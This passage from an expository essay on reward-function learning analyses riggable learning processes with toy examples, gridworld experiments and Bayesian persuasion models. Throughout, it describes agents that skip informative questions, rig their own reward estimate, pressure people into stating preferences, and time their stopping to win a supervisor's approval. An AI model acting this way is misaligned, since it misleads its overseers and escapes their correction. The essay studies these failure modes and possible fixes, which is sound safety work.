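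The reader suggested that the agent rank its actions by its current estimate of the reward and update only after it sees the results. *Cake, or death!* shows what goes wrong if such an agent also controls its questions. At 50:50, it values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to either, so the agent values asking at only 1. It would rather produce the deaths straight away, even if it has no idea what the answer would be.

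Armstrong and colleagues precisely define the mistake in the heroin and penalised-question examples. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty to a second policy if, under every reward function the agent might learn, every outcome of the second scores higher than every outcome of the first. A policy that maximises nominal value under an unriggable process never does this (their Proposition 6).

The proof draws a dividing line for each reward function, between the worst score of the better policy and the best score of the worse one. In the penalised question, the lines could be 9.5 and 0.5:

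| | Banker reward function | Doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |
| Dividing line | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |

If the process were unriggable, the average reward function would be the same whichever parent the child asked. The same weights would then apply to all three rows, so asking the father would score above the weighted line, asking the mother would score below it, and the mother could never be the better choice. But in this riggable process, asking the mother puts all the weight on the banker column, and asking the father puts it all on the doctor column. The child can therefore prefer asking the mother, which scores 9, to asking the father, which scores 1, even though the 9 is below the line for its column and the 1 is above the line for its own.

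Theorem 7 adds a kind of converse. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves weighted averages, but does not change the rule for learning from answers. The proof finds a point where two actions lead to different average reward functions. It then picks new rewards under which one action always scores 1 less than the other, but steers learning towards a reward function that more than makes up for the loss.

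Suppose a child with two questions follows the last-answer rule and has just heard "easy". As in the penalised question, the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor one gives 1, whatever the child does. Asking again also earns a bonus of 1 under both reward functions. Stopping keeps the banker reward function and is worth 10, while asking again is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.5. The child stops, although asking again would score 1 more under either reward function, and it would do the same for any bonus below 4.5.

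The relabelling matters because a riggable process may cause no trouble with its existing rewards. If both careers gave a reward of 1, the child would have no reason to accept the mother's penalty. A designer who saw no strange behaviour in tests with equal rewards might still see it later if one reward became easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues observed such a sacrifice in one of their grid experiments. The mother was certain to say "banker", and the agent could have gone straight to the money for a reward of 9.9. But its estimate would not reach certainty until it had asked her, so it learned to walk over, ask a question whose answer it could predict, and walk back. This earned 9.5, which was worse under both reward functions.

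The words "with certainty" matter in Proposition 6. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* points out that even a good learner may choose a policy that does worse on average under every reward function taken separately. Suppose each career is worth 1 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, and doing nothing is worth 0. A child that asks and follows a reliable answer averages (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5 under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. It should still ask, because it chooses each career only when that career is right, and so always earns 1.

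### Whether conserving expected evidence is enough

Bayesians often call the martingale property conservation of expected evidence. Researchers have disagreed about how much protection it gives. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that agents that infer people's rewards from their behaviour would still have an incentive to manipulate them. In the comments, he described a robot that must deliver something to a person's home or office. The office takes more energy to reach. If home counts as the right destination whenever the person says "home", the robot will make them say it if it can.

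Paul Christiano, first author on the Atari experiments, replied that a sensible Bayesian agent wouldn't do this. If the robot knows that its threats produced the word "home", it can't learn anything from the word about what the person wants. If it doesn't know this, it has no reason to make threats. Christiano said he could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared. He allowed that a designer could create the problem by directly specifying how the agent should update, without a model of what the answers mean, or by letting the agent's actions determine what people want, but he thought nobody would build either kind of agent.

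The last-answer, running-share and unasked-default rules all fall under the first exception. Each is easy to write down, and none needs a model of why people answer as they do. So Christiano's argument explains why these rules fail, but his confidence that designers will avoid them looks too strong. Armstrong replied that most proposals for learning values violate the requirement that the agent's actions not determine the values, and that he had yet to see a decent Bayesian proposal.

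Another commenter, jessicata, gave a numerical example. An agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which would make giving it worth 5, and a 60% chance that they don't, which would make it worth −5. It believes people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving the drug has an expected value of −1 and teaches the agent nothing extra, so the agent doesn't give it. Armstrong answered that the agent might correctly predict that the person would ask for more after a forced dose, and interpret this as a real preference for being forced. Christiano objected that this requires one model to predict what people do and another to interpret it, whereas a normal Bayesian agent uses a single model for both. The child that knows its relatives flip coins, but updates as if they were reliable, also predicts with one model and interprets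 with another.

Armstrong also argued that conservation isn't sufficient even when it holds for every sequence of actions, because an agent could force a person to answer at random without changing the average estimate. He wanted a stronger, conditional version of the property. Suppose the child starts at 0.5. In the cases where an honest relative would say "hard" and settle the matter, an honest answer would take the estimate to 0, but a forced coin flip would leave it at 0.5 on average. Compared with an honest answer, forcing therefore raises the estimate in these cases and lowers it equally in the others. Armstrong is right about this. Christiano's stronger requirement is that values be fixed before the agent acts and that the agent understand what its answers are evidence of. This rules the trick out, because a forced random answer is then not evidence.

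The argument resumed two years later under *Reward function learning*. One participant proposed an AI that asks whichever questions have the greatest value of information. Another objected that it might then look for a series of questions that leads people to say they want to be lobotomised and drugged into permanent pleasure. The first replied that a question has little value if the AI can already predict the answer, since it should have updated in advance. The objector answered that this fails if asking a human counts as permission to go ahead rather than as a way to learn something. The agent on the grid had the same problem when it went to hear an answer it already knew. The first participant also conceded that the proposal offers no protection if the AI is almost certain, and wrong, about what people want, since it would then see little value in asking.

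## Scoring the agent by its own estimate and by the true reward

The last-answer and running-share rules raise the child's nominal value, the score it gives itself, but its parents care about its true value. If the child's estimate is the correct posterior, the two values are equal under every stopping rule. If the child is wrong about how reliable its relatives are, the two values can differ, and stopping at a good moment may then raise the nominal value without raising the true value.

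### Why the two scores agree for a correct posterior

Let h be the child's full record when it stops, and a the career it then chooses. Write B(a) for what that career earns under the banker reward function and D(a) for what it earns under the doctor one. The child's nominal score is

b(h) × B(a) + (1 − b(h)) × D(a)

Now take all the cases that end with this same record. Banking is the right career in some proportion of them, b\*(h), which is the correct posterior. The average true score in these cases is therefore

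b\*(h) × B(a) + (1 − b\*(h)) × D(a)

If b equals b\*, the two expressions are equal for every record at which the child might stop. A stopping rule changes how often each record occurs, but it changes the weights in both averages equally, so the averages remain equal.

For example, when the hundred children stop asking after a first "easy" and otherwise ask twice, the right career still goes to 40 of the 50 who hear "easy" first, 8 of the 16 who hear "hard, easy" and 32 of the 34 who hear "hard" twice. Together these children earn 400 + 80 + 32 = 512, or 5.12 for each of the hundred, the same as their nominal value.

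The argument doesn't require the child to choose well. A child that perversely goes into medicine at b = 0.8 gives itself a score of 0.2, and earns 0.2 on average. It does require the following:

- One reward function is right from the start, and nothing the child does changes which one.
- The child's starting estimate matches how often each reward function is right in the cases that make up the average.
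- The child uses the correct probabilities for the answers, including any tendency of relatives to make the same mistakes.
- The estimate takes account of everything that affects when the child stops and what it does next. A child that stops on a hint it has left out of b doesn't meet this condition.

Subtracting the true score from the nominal one shows what an error in the estimate does:

nominal − true = (b − b\*) × (B(a) − D(a))

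A child's score by its own estimate exceeds its score by the true reward by 10 × (b − b\*) if it goes into banking, and by b\* − b if it goes into medicine. Overestimating the easy reward by 0.1 therefore inflates a banker's score by 1, while overestimating the hard reward by 0.1 inflates a doctor's score by only 0.1.

### Relatives who are less reliable than the child believes

Suppose the child believes that its relatives are right 80% of the time, but they are right only 60% of the time. After one "easy" answer, its probability for "easy" still moves to 0.8, although the correct posterior is 0.6. After two, it moves to 16/17 (0.94), when it should be 9/13 (0.69).

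Both answers are "easy" with probability 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.26, and both are "hard" with the same probability. A child that always asks twice therefore has a nominal value of

0.26 × 160/17 + 0.48 × 5 + 0.26 × 16/17 = 5.09

A child that stops after a first "easy" does so half the time, hears "hard, easy" with probability 0.24 and hears "hard, hard" with probability 0.26. Its nominal value is

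0.5 × 8 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.26 × 16/17 = 5.44

Under both plans, the child goes into medicine only if it hears "hard" twice. This happens to 16% of future bankers and 36% of future doctors, so each plan's true value is (0.84 × 10 + 0.36 × 1) / 2 = 4.38. The table adds two other plans and shows what the child expects from each plan before it starts.

| Plan | What the child expects | Nominal value | True value | Average final estimate |
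|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Always ask twice | 5.12 | 5.09 | 4.38 | 0.5 |
| Stop after a first "easy", otherwise ask twice | 5.12 | 5.44 | 4.38 | 0.535 |
| Ask without limit until b reaches 0.8 | 5.375 | 6.83 | 5.17 | 0.667 |

Stopping early raises the nominal value because the child's high estimates are too high and tend to fall with further questions. After a first "easy", the child expects to hear "easy" again with probability 0.68, but the real probability is 0.52, so another question would lower b from 0.8 to 0.52 × 0.94 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.73 on average. After a first "hard", another question would raise b from 0.2 to 0.27 on average. A child that stops only after "easy" keeps the estimates that are too high, while further answers correct the ones that are too low. With two fixed questions, the errors in each direction cancel, so a designer who checked only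 the average estimate would not detect them.

With unlimited questions, the child reaches 0.8 in 5/6 of all cases. A correct posterior could reach it in at most 62.5% of cases, and only 60% of the children who stop there should become bankers. The nominal value of 6.83 overstates the true reward, since a child who knew the truth could earn at most 5.5 on average.

The true value of 4.38 is lower than the 5 the child would earn by not asking at all, and all the loss comes from children who hear "hard" twice. They believe the chance that they should be bankers is only 1 in 17, so they choose medicine. The correct chance is 4 in 13, which makes banking worth 3.08 and medicine 0.69. With relatives this unreliable, a child should hear six more "hard" answers than "easy" ones before it chooses medicine. The child with no limit does better because it keeps collecting answers when b stays low.

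If the child makes a different mistake about the relatives, a different stopping rule raises its nominal value. If it believes they are 60% reliable when they are 80% reliable, its estimates are too moderate, and further answers tend to make them more extreme. Stopping after a first "easy" then lowers its nominal value from 5 to 4.85, while stopping after a first "hard" raises it to 5.15. The true value is 5 in every case, because two answers never persuade this child to leave banking.

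A child may also treat its relatives' answers as independent when the second relative merely repeats the first. If the relatives are right 80% of the time, the child can raise its nominal value by asking again only after hearing "easy". Half the time it hears "easy" twice and scores itself 9.41. Otherwise it stops after one answer, gives "easy" a probability of 0.2, and scores itself 2. Its average score is 5.71, but it becomes a banker every time, for a true value of 5.

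More answers will eventually correct the child whose relatives are right 60% of the time, but some errors grow with the evidence. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes a statistician who compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 80% of the time, when the actual coin lands heads 55% of the time. The evidence increasingly favours the wrong conclusion that the coin is fair. The same could happen to the child if its relatives recommend banking 70% of the time when banking is right and 60% of the time when medicine is right. If the child thinks they are 80% reliable either way, it will become certain of banking in both cases. Its nominal value approaches 10 as it asks more questions, while its true value approaches 5.

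### Who can exploit the difference

A child that plans with its own wrong model expects no gain from stopping after a first "easy". It values each plan as if its relatives were 80% reliable, and gets 5.12 whether it stops or always asks twice. If questions carry a penalty, it will stop early to avoid it and get the extra nominal value unintentionally. If it discovered that its relatives were only 60% reliable and updated b accordingly, the extra value would disappear. The child could exploit its discovery only if it used the new figure to plan and the old one to update, like the child described earlier that knows its relatives flip coins.

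Training can produce this gain even if nobody foresees it. Suppose an engineer tests many stopping rules with real relatives, records the score each child gives itself, and keeps the rule with the highest average. The engineer might rely on these scores because nobody can observe which career was right. The relatives in the trials are actually 60% reliable, so the rule that stops after a first "easy" averages 5.44 and the rule that always asks twice averages 5.09. With about 600 trials of each rule, the gap would be about twice its standard error, so detecting it wouldn't take a large training run. If only the first three plans in the table were available, the engineer would discard "never ask", which has the lowest nominal value but the highest true value.

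The resulting child would stop asking questions when its estimate favoured the easy reward, as in the original worry. It would do this because children with the habit scored well, even if it didn't want an easy life or know that its relatives were unreliable.

### When the starting estimate is wrong

The child can also get its starting estimate wrong. Suppose relatives really are 80% reliable and the child starts at 0.5, but only 30% of children should become bankers.

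| Plan | Nominal value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 5 | 3 |
| Stop after a first "easy", otherwise ask twice | 4.27 | 3.33 |
| Always ask twice | 4.10 | 3.33 |

Asking questions raises the true value but lowers the nominal value, because the answers tend to lower the child's inflated estimate. Training on nominal value would therefore select the child that never asks.

*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that if the truth is fixed, any prior that leaves room for doubt is wrong, and inferences based on it are no longer guaranteed to be valid.

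This matters for an agent that trains with only one person or household, where the same reward function is right every time. In the next table, relatives are 80% reliable and the child starts each trial at 0.5, but the right career never varies.

| Plan | Nominal, medicine always right | True, medicine always right | Nominal, banking always right | True, banking always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
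| Never ask | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Stop after a first "easy", otherwise ask twice | 3.00 | 0.64 | 7.24 | 9.6 |
| Always ask twice | 2.58 | 0.64 | 7.66 | 9.6 |

Nominal and true value agree in every row when averaged over the two careers, as they should, but not within either career. If medicine is always right, training on nominal value favours a child that never asks and always chooses the wrong career. If banking is always right, it favours a child that keeps asking, although the answers can only mislead it. So even an agent with accurate beliefs about its relatives can learn to avoid questions if all its training is in cases where the hard reward is right.

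Companies meet the same problem in A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to different visitors. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports simulations that compare a Bayesian method's expected losses with its actual losses. The two matched when the prior was the distribution that had generated the data, but a flat prior did not guarantee a match. With the right prior, the Bayesian method's stated ranges missed the true value at the moment of stopping exactly the intended 5% of the time, but with any error in the prior they missed it more often. Ranges designed to hold at every stopping time missed it less than 5% of the time.

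### What de Heide and Grünwald's simulations found

The simulations that defend Bayesian optional stopping draw the truth from the researcher's own prior, so they meet the conditions for the nominal and true values to agree. *Worked-out examples of the adequacy of Bayesian optional stopping* (Tendeiro, Kiers and van Ravenzwaaij, 2021) replaced some of these simulations with exact calculations and confirmed the result for a fixed sample and for one step of optional stopping. De Heide and Grünwald drew the truth from a source other than the researcher's prior.

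De Heide and Grünwald simulated a researcher testing whether a new fertiliser changes the height of wheat, which averages 1 metre with the old one. The researcher doesn't know how large an effect to expect and uses a standard Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails that allow for enormous effects. De Heide and Grünwald first drew the size of each real effect from this prior. The researcher's stated odds matched the actual ones, both with ten observations and with optional stopping.

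They then set the average height with the new fertiliser to 1.3 metres in every experiment with a real effect. With ten observations, the stated odds were somewhat wrong but still rose roughly in line with the actual ones. The mismatch was much worse when the researcher sampled until the odds reached 10 to 1, or until there were 25 observations. In experiments that stopped early, the stated odds were on average significantly higher than the actual ones. Other average heights gave similar results.

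The Cauchy prior partly explains this. It gives a lot of weight to large effects, which would often push the odds to 10 to 1 within a few observations. The effect in this simulation was only 0.3 standard deviations, so reaching 10 to 1 early depended more on luck than the stated odds implied. A researcher who stops at that point records the lucky run before later data can correct it, like the child with 60% relatives that stops at 0.8.

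De Heide and Grünwald found the same pattern with yes-or-no data. They simulated surveys of 100 men and 100 women to test whether the two groups vote differently. In half of the simulations, 50% of each group preferred the Democrats. In the other half, 45% of men and 55% of women did. Stated and actual odds roughly agreed when the sample size was fixed, but optional stopping removed even that rough relationship.

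De Heide and Grünwald doubt that many researchers really believe a prior like this one. If corn normally grows to 2 metres, a standard Cauchy prior gives a chance of more than 1 in 20 that a new fertiliser adds at least 6 metres. A standard normal prior puts the chance at about 1 in a billion.

They also proposed a bet about a possibly biased coin. The bettor wins 11 cents if the coin's chance of heads is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and pays 100 cents if it is within 0.01 of one half. A common default prior makes this bet favourable because it gives the extreme values about ten times the probability of the central ones. They asked several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior whether they would take the bet, and most refused. The designer of a reward-learning agent could test the agent's starting estimate in the same way, by asking whether they would take the bets it makes favourable.

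Even a researcher who believes a prior may hold it only vaguely, and de Heide and Grünwald argue that optional stopping makes the conclusions more sensitive to small errors in the prior. That seems right for the child too. With 60% relatives, the nominal value is too high by 0.71 if the child always asks twice and by 1.06 if it stops after a first "easy".

Inflated odds don't always lead to bad decisions. De Heide and Grünwald cite another simulation study, in which researchers sampled at least 20 observations and then stopped when the odds passed a threshold in either direction. With a threshold of 7, they missed fewer than 4% of effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and they needed considerably fewer observations than a standard test. Similarly, the child that asks without limit greatly overestimates its own value, but its true value of 5.17 is still higher than that of never asking.

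How much this matters depends on the stakes. For exploratory research, Hendriksen and colleagues treat calibration averaged over the prior as a useful sanity check. For a study such as a clinical trial, they argue that most researchers would want guarantees that hold even if the prior is imperfect. The same applies to a reward-learning agent whose mistakes would be seriously harmful.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* shows how much the choice of evidence measure can affect the rate of false alarms. In 10,000 simulations, a fair coin was tossed until the evidence against fairness reached 20 to 1, or until 500 tosses. A ratio that compared "fair" with one alternative chosen in advance gave a false alarm in 4.2% of runs, within the theoretical limit of 5%. A ratio based on maximum likelihood, which fits the alternative to the tosses already seen, gave a false alarm in 22.5%. A child would risk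 a similar error if it guessed its relatives' reliability from their answers and then treated that guess as known when weighing the same answers.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the difference between nominal and true value experimentally, using the agent that walks around a small grid. Unlike the child with 60% relatives, this agent never misjudges an answer's reliability. Its estimate goes wrong because of the rule that turns answers into a reward function.

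The grid has four columns and three rows, with north at the top, and the agent starts closer to its father than to its mother.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | | Money | | |
| **Middle row** | Father | Agent | | Mother |
| **Bottom row** | | Stethoscope | | |

Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The money is worth 10 under its own reward function, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under its own. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. Its estimate stays at one half until the first answer, which is final. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall, or after ten turns.

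The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. There are 36 situations, because the agent can be on any of 12 squares and can be certain of banking, certain of medicine or undecided. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but explores 10% of the time. After each move, it adjusts its estimate towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate for its new situation. These adjustments become smaller as it repeats the same action in the same situation. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup and plotted the average.

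An agent trained by Q-learning can learn to avoid a question without predicting what its parents will say or understanding what it is avoiding. If both parents always say "doctor", the agent learns that going straight to the money is worth 4.9 by its own estimate. Going west to the father makes it certain of medicine, and the best it can then do is walk back and collect the stethoscope, for a total of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Because 0.7 is less than 4.9, it learns to skip the question and go straight to the money.

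Armstrong and colleagues compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function is whatever the mother would say if asked first, whether or not the agent asks her. They treated that reward function as the true one for both agents and tested the agents under four priors over what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its nominal value | Its true value | Counterfactual agent |
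|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The learning process is riggable in the first two rows, unriggable but influenceable in the third, and uninfluenceable in the fourth. Only the fourth row meets all the conditions for a correct posterior. Equal scores don't show that a learning process is sound, because nominal and true value also agree in the first row, where the agent makes a pointless trip to its mother.

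In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. Reaching the money or stethoscope takes three turns via him and five via the mother, so asking him saves 0.2. The expected nominal value is (9.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. When they agree, it averages 5.2, so its true value is (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. This is much worse than going straight to the money without asking anyone, which has a true value of 4.9 because the mother says "banker" half the time.

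The training curves show the value each agent assigns to its own policy, so they would mislead anyone using them to choose between the agents. In the second row, the standard agent settles at 4.9 and the counterfactual agent at 0.9. In the third, they settle at 5.2 and 5.0. The standard agent looks better in both rows, although its true value is lower.

The true values depend on the stipulation that the mother's answer is correct, since nothing in the grid makes her a better judge of careers than the father. Armstrong and colleagues made her answer correct by choosing a default policy that walks east to her. If they had chosen the father's answer, the standard agent in the third row would have had a true value of 5.2, and an agent that walked to the mother and followed her advice would have had 2.25. In the fourth row the parents always agree, so it doesn't matter whose answer counts as true.

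## When a supervisor acts on the agent's estimate

When questions are free, a child that chooses its own career gains nothing, as judged by a correct posterior, from stopping on good news. But suppose a parent makes the choice and will pay for banking school once b is at least 0.8. The child wants to go whether or not banking is the right career, so permission is worth 1 to it and refusal is worth 0. The child can now profit by choosing when to stop, even though it asks fair questions, updates by Bayes' rule and reports b honestly.

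### More permissions from honest reports

If the parent insists on exactly three questions, the child gets permission when at least two answers are "easy". The chance of this is 0.896 if banking is right and 0.104 if medicine is right. The table compares this rule with two others that let the child choose when to stop. Its figures are shares of all children.

| Questions | Permitted | Rightly | Wrongly |
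|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three | 50% | 44.8% | 5.2% |
| Up to three, stopping at 0.8 | 58% | 46.4% | 11.6% |
| No limit, stopping at 0.8 | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

The extra 8% in the second row are all children who would hear "easy, hard, hard" if they had to ask three questions. They would then finish at b = 0.2, and the parent would refuse. Only one in five of them should become a banker. When they are allowed to stop early, they stop after the first answer and don't hear the two "hard" ones.

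Every report is still calibrated, so exactly 80% of the permitted children in the second and third rows should become bankers. With three compulsory questions, the proportion is 89.6%, because some children hear "easy" three times and report 64/65. Children who stop early give the parent only the minimum evidence needed for permission.

Suppose a right permission is worth 1 to the parent, a wrong one −4 and a refusal 0. Permission and refusal are then worth the same at b = 0.8, which explains the threshold. Three compulsory questions are worth 0.448 − 4 × 0.052 = 0.24 to the parent. Both stopping rules are worth 0, the same as refusing every child without asking anyone.

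### Why a threshold changes the result

Free information never hurts the child when its payoff is a convex function of b. Here the payoff isn't convex, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when b reaches 0.8. At 0.8, another "easy" answer would gain the child nothing, and a "hard" one would lose it permission. Below 0.8, the child has no permission to lose, so it keeps asking.

A child that does care about the right career can have the same incentive. Suppose its rewards are again 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, and it goes into medicine if the parent refuses. It expects 4.48 + 0.448 = 4.928 with three compulsory questions, and 4.64 + 0.384 = 5.024 if it may stop at 0.8. At b = 0.5 the child would choose banking but the parent would refuse, so the child has reason to avoid an answer that could lower b to 0.5. With unlimited free questions, this child would keep asking until it knew the truth,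 because that is worth more to it than stopping at 0.8, while a child that values permission itself would still stop.

### Bayesian persuasion

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much one person can gain by choosing what another will learn, if the other person is fully rational and knows about the choice. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result.

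A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge's probability of guilt is then exactly 0.5 for each of these 60, so she convicts them all.

An honest experiment splits the starting estimate into several possible estimates that average back to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. For any split with the right average, there is an experiment that produces it. The person choosing the experiment, whom they call the sender, therefore only needs to find the split with the highest average payoff.

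We can find the sender's best payoff by plotting its payoff against the estimate and joining points on the graph with straight lines. Each split gives a payoff equal to the height of one of these lines, or of a mixture of several, at the starting estimate. The best achievable payoff is the height there of the lowest concave curve that never passes below the graph, called the concave envelope or concave closure. A concave curve never passes below a straight line between two of its points. The sender can't gain by revealing anything if the payoff is already concave, and does best by revealing everything if it is convex.

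For the child, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at b = 0 to 1 at b = 0.8 and is flat after that. Its height at b = 0.5 is

0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

This matches the earlier limit on how often a posterior can reach a target, and it applies to any honest experiment. A single question could reach this limit if the relative always answered "easy" when banking was right and a quarter of the time when medicine was right. With ordinary 80% relatives and no limit on questions, the child gets the same result by stopping once the estimate reaches 0.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication, including unverifiable messages, would give the sender a higher expected payoff.

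### Persuasion by stopping

Unlike the prosecutor, who can design any investigation, the child can only decide when to stop. Brocas and Carrillo (2007) studied this more limited power in *Influence through ignorance*. Their working paper, *A Theory of Influence* (2005), describes a leader, such as a committee chair, who can gather as much evidence as he likes for free. Each piece is right with a fixed probability above one half, and everyone sees it immediately. When the leader stops, a second person picks one of three actions. The leader ranks these actions in the same order whichever one is right.

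If the middle action is worth little to the leader, he stops only when the evidence reaches the threshold for his favourite action or makes him almost certain that it is wrong. With the child's figures, the formulas give him a 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 chance of getting his favourite action overall, and a 0.25 chance of getting it if it is wrong. Apart from any effect of the size of the jumps in the estimate, more reliable evidence gets him to a stopping point sooner without changing these chances.

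The leader, here the child, stops sooner when the middle action is more valuable. Suppose the parent will pay for a general business course if b is at least 0.2 but below 0.8, and the child values this course at 0.5. After one question, b is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the child stops in both cases, for an average payoff of 0.75. Asking more questions after a "hard" answer would risk losing the course for a one-in-four chance of banking school.

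In this model, the leader knows exactly as much as the other person, so she learns nothing about the truth from his decision to stop. He also gives up the chance to learn it himself, which can backfire. USC's *Too Much Information?* (2008), a press release about the study, gives the example of a drug company that stops after early trials show no short-term side effects. Five years after Merck introduced the painkiller Vioxx, a study that Merck had funded for another purpose showed a higher risk of heart attacks.

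*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) added costs and compared ways of dividing power. An informer pays for research and gains a fixed amount from approval, whether or not approval is right. An evaluator sees all the results, gains if approval is right and loses if it is wrong. Evidence arrives continuously, and both sides value later payoffs less.

- Under informer authority, the informer may request approval only once, and the evaluator must accept or refuse on the evidence so far. The informer stops as soon as approval breaks even for the evaluator, who gets no value from the research. As costs and impatience vanish, the result approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's optimum, although the informer never commits to a plan.
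- Without commitment, the evaluator can answer a request by waiting for more evidence. Approval is worth nothing at the break-even point, so waiting there costs the evaluator nothing, and the approval standard ends up higher. The informer responds by abandoning unpromising research sooner.
- With evaluator commitment, the evaluator announces a standard in advance. The best one is usually above the break-even point but below the standard without commitment, because a slightly easier target persuades the informer to do more research.

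Henry and Ottaviani compare informer authority to early drug regulation in the United States, when companies could largely decide when to bring drugs to market. They compare evaluator commitment to the system after 1962, when the Food and Drug Administration could set standards in advance.

If research is free and nobody minds waiting, evaluator commitment leads to full information and no mistakes. If research is costly enough, informer authority gives the higher combined payoff, partly because the informer gives up less readily. But the combined payoff includes the informer's benefit from approval. A parent may want to count that benefit when a child wishes to go to banking school, but the designer of an agent that values permission for its own sake may not want to count it.

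### What the supervisor can do about it

A parent who knows the stopping rule has to allow for it by changing the conditions for permission. Discounting the child's report would be a mistake, because 80% of the children who report 0.8 should become bankers. The table shows some options, assuming that the child maximizes its chance of permission minus any penalty for asking. The last column uses the parent's payoffs from above.

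| The parent's rule | Permitted | Wrongly permitted | Future bankers refused | Value to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three questions, threshold 0.8 | 56.5% | 6.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| No limit, threshold 0.94 | 53.1% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.375 |
| No limit, threshold 0.98 | 50.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.47 |
| At most three questions, threshold 0.94 | 34% | 2% | 18% | 0.24 |
| Threshold 0.8, each question costs the child 0.1 | 59.5% | 11.9% | 2.4% | 0 |
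| Threshold 0.94, each question costs the child 0.1 | 40.5% | 2.4% | 11.9% | 0.29 |

Raising the threshold works very well when questions are free and unlimited. Each extra "easy" answer that the parent demands cuts wrong permissions by three quarters, and every child who should become a banker eventually becomes one. A threshold of 0.98 is worth 0.47 to the parent, compared with 0.5 for knowing everything.

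A minimum of three questions is worth the same to the parent as exactly three, although it leads to slightly more wrong permissions. A child below 0.8 after three questions keeps asking until it reaches the threshold, if it ever does. This raises the permission rate by 6.5 percentage points. The parent neither gains nor loses from these extra permissions, because these children stop exactly at the break-even point.

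The parent must also be able to hold to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.98 and a child stops at 16/17, or 0.94, and refuses to ask anyone else. Giving permission is now worth 16/17 − 4/17 = 0.71 to the parent, and withholding it is worth nothing. If the child knows that the parent will give in, the announced threshold has no effect. But if the parent can keep sending the child back for more answers, the child's refusal is not a credible threat.

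Raising the threshold helps the parent even less if the child is penalized for asking. If the child loses 0.1 for each question and the threshold is 0.8, it gives up after hearing two more "hard" answers than "easy" ones. At a threshold of 0.94, it gives up after hearing one more. The higher threshold cuts wrong permissions from 11.9% to 2.4% but raises wrongful refusals from 2.4% to 11.9%. This parent still gains, because a wrong permission is four times as bad as a right one is good. If the parent kept raising the threshold, the child would eventually stop asking.

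McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, found that when an agent can quit, the best approval threshold depends on the evidence so far and falls over time. In an earlier version, as Henry and Ottaviani describe it, the evaluator keeps the initial standard until the agent is about to quit, then gradually lowers it, though never below the break-even point. The supervisor therefore eases the standard after bad news, which keeps the agent asking.

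A parent who can check independently may not need to announce a threshold. Suppose the parent can learn the truth at a cost of 0.3. At b = 0.8, checking is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the parent would check instead of giving permission. Checking stops being worthwhile only above b = 0.925. A child with free, unlimited questions therefore keeps asking until b reaches 16/17, wrong permissions fall from 12.5% to 3.1%, and the parent never checks. Brocas and Carrillo prove this pattern in their model, where the leader's advantage shrinks as the cost of checking falls and vanishes when checking is free. According to USC, competition between sources of information also reduces the leader's advantage.

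All these replies assume the parent sees every answer. If the child can hide answers but can't forge them, a parent who knows which questions the child asked can treat any missing answer as "hard", which removes the benefit of hiding it. Henry and Ottaviani note that the evaluator must be able to see how long the research lasted. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that even a sender who runs experiments and chooses which results to disclose can sometimes achieve the prosecutor's outcome, because the receiver takes the selection into account.

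A supervisor with many cases could also limit the total number of permissions. In an example from *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026), the receiver lets the sender choose any experiment available to him but sets a quota for approvals and a minimum standard of evidence. The sender then gains nothing extra from an experiment that could produce more approvals than the quota. A parent of a hundred children who knows that half should become bankers could permit at most 50, and only at an estimate of 0.8 or above. Children with three questions each would no longer gain by stopping early, though they would have no reason to continue either. The quota also depends on the parent's figure of one half being correct. If 70 of the children should become bankers, the parent will refuse at least 20 of them.

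## Designs that remove the gain and tests that reveal it

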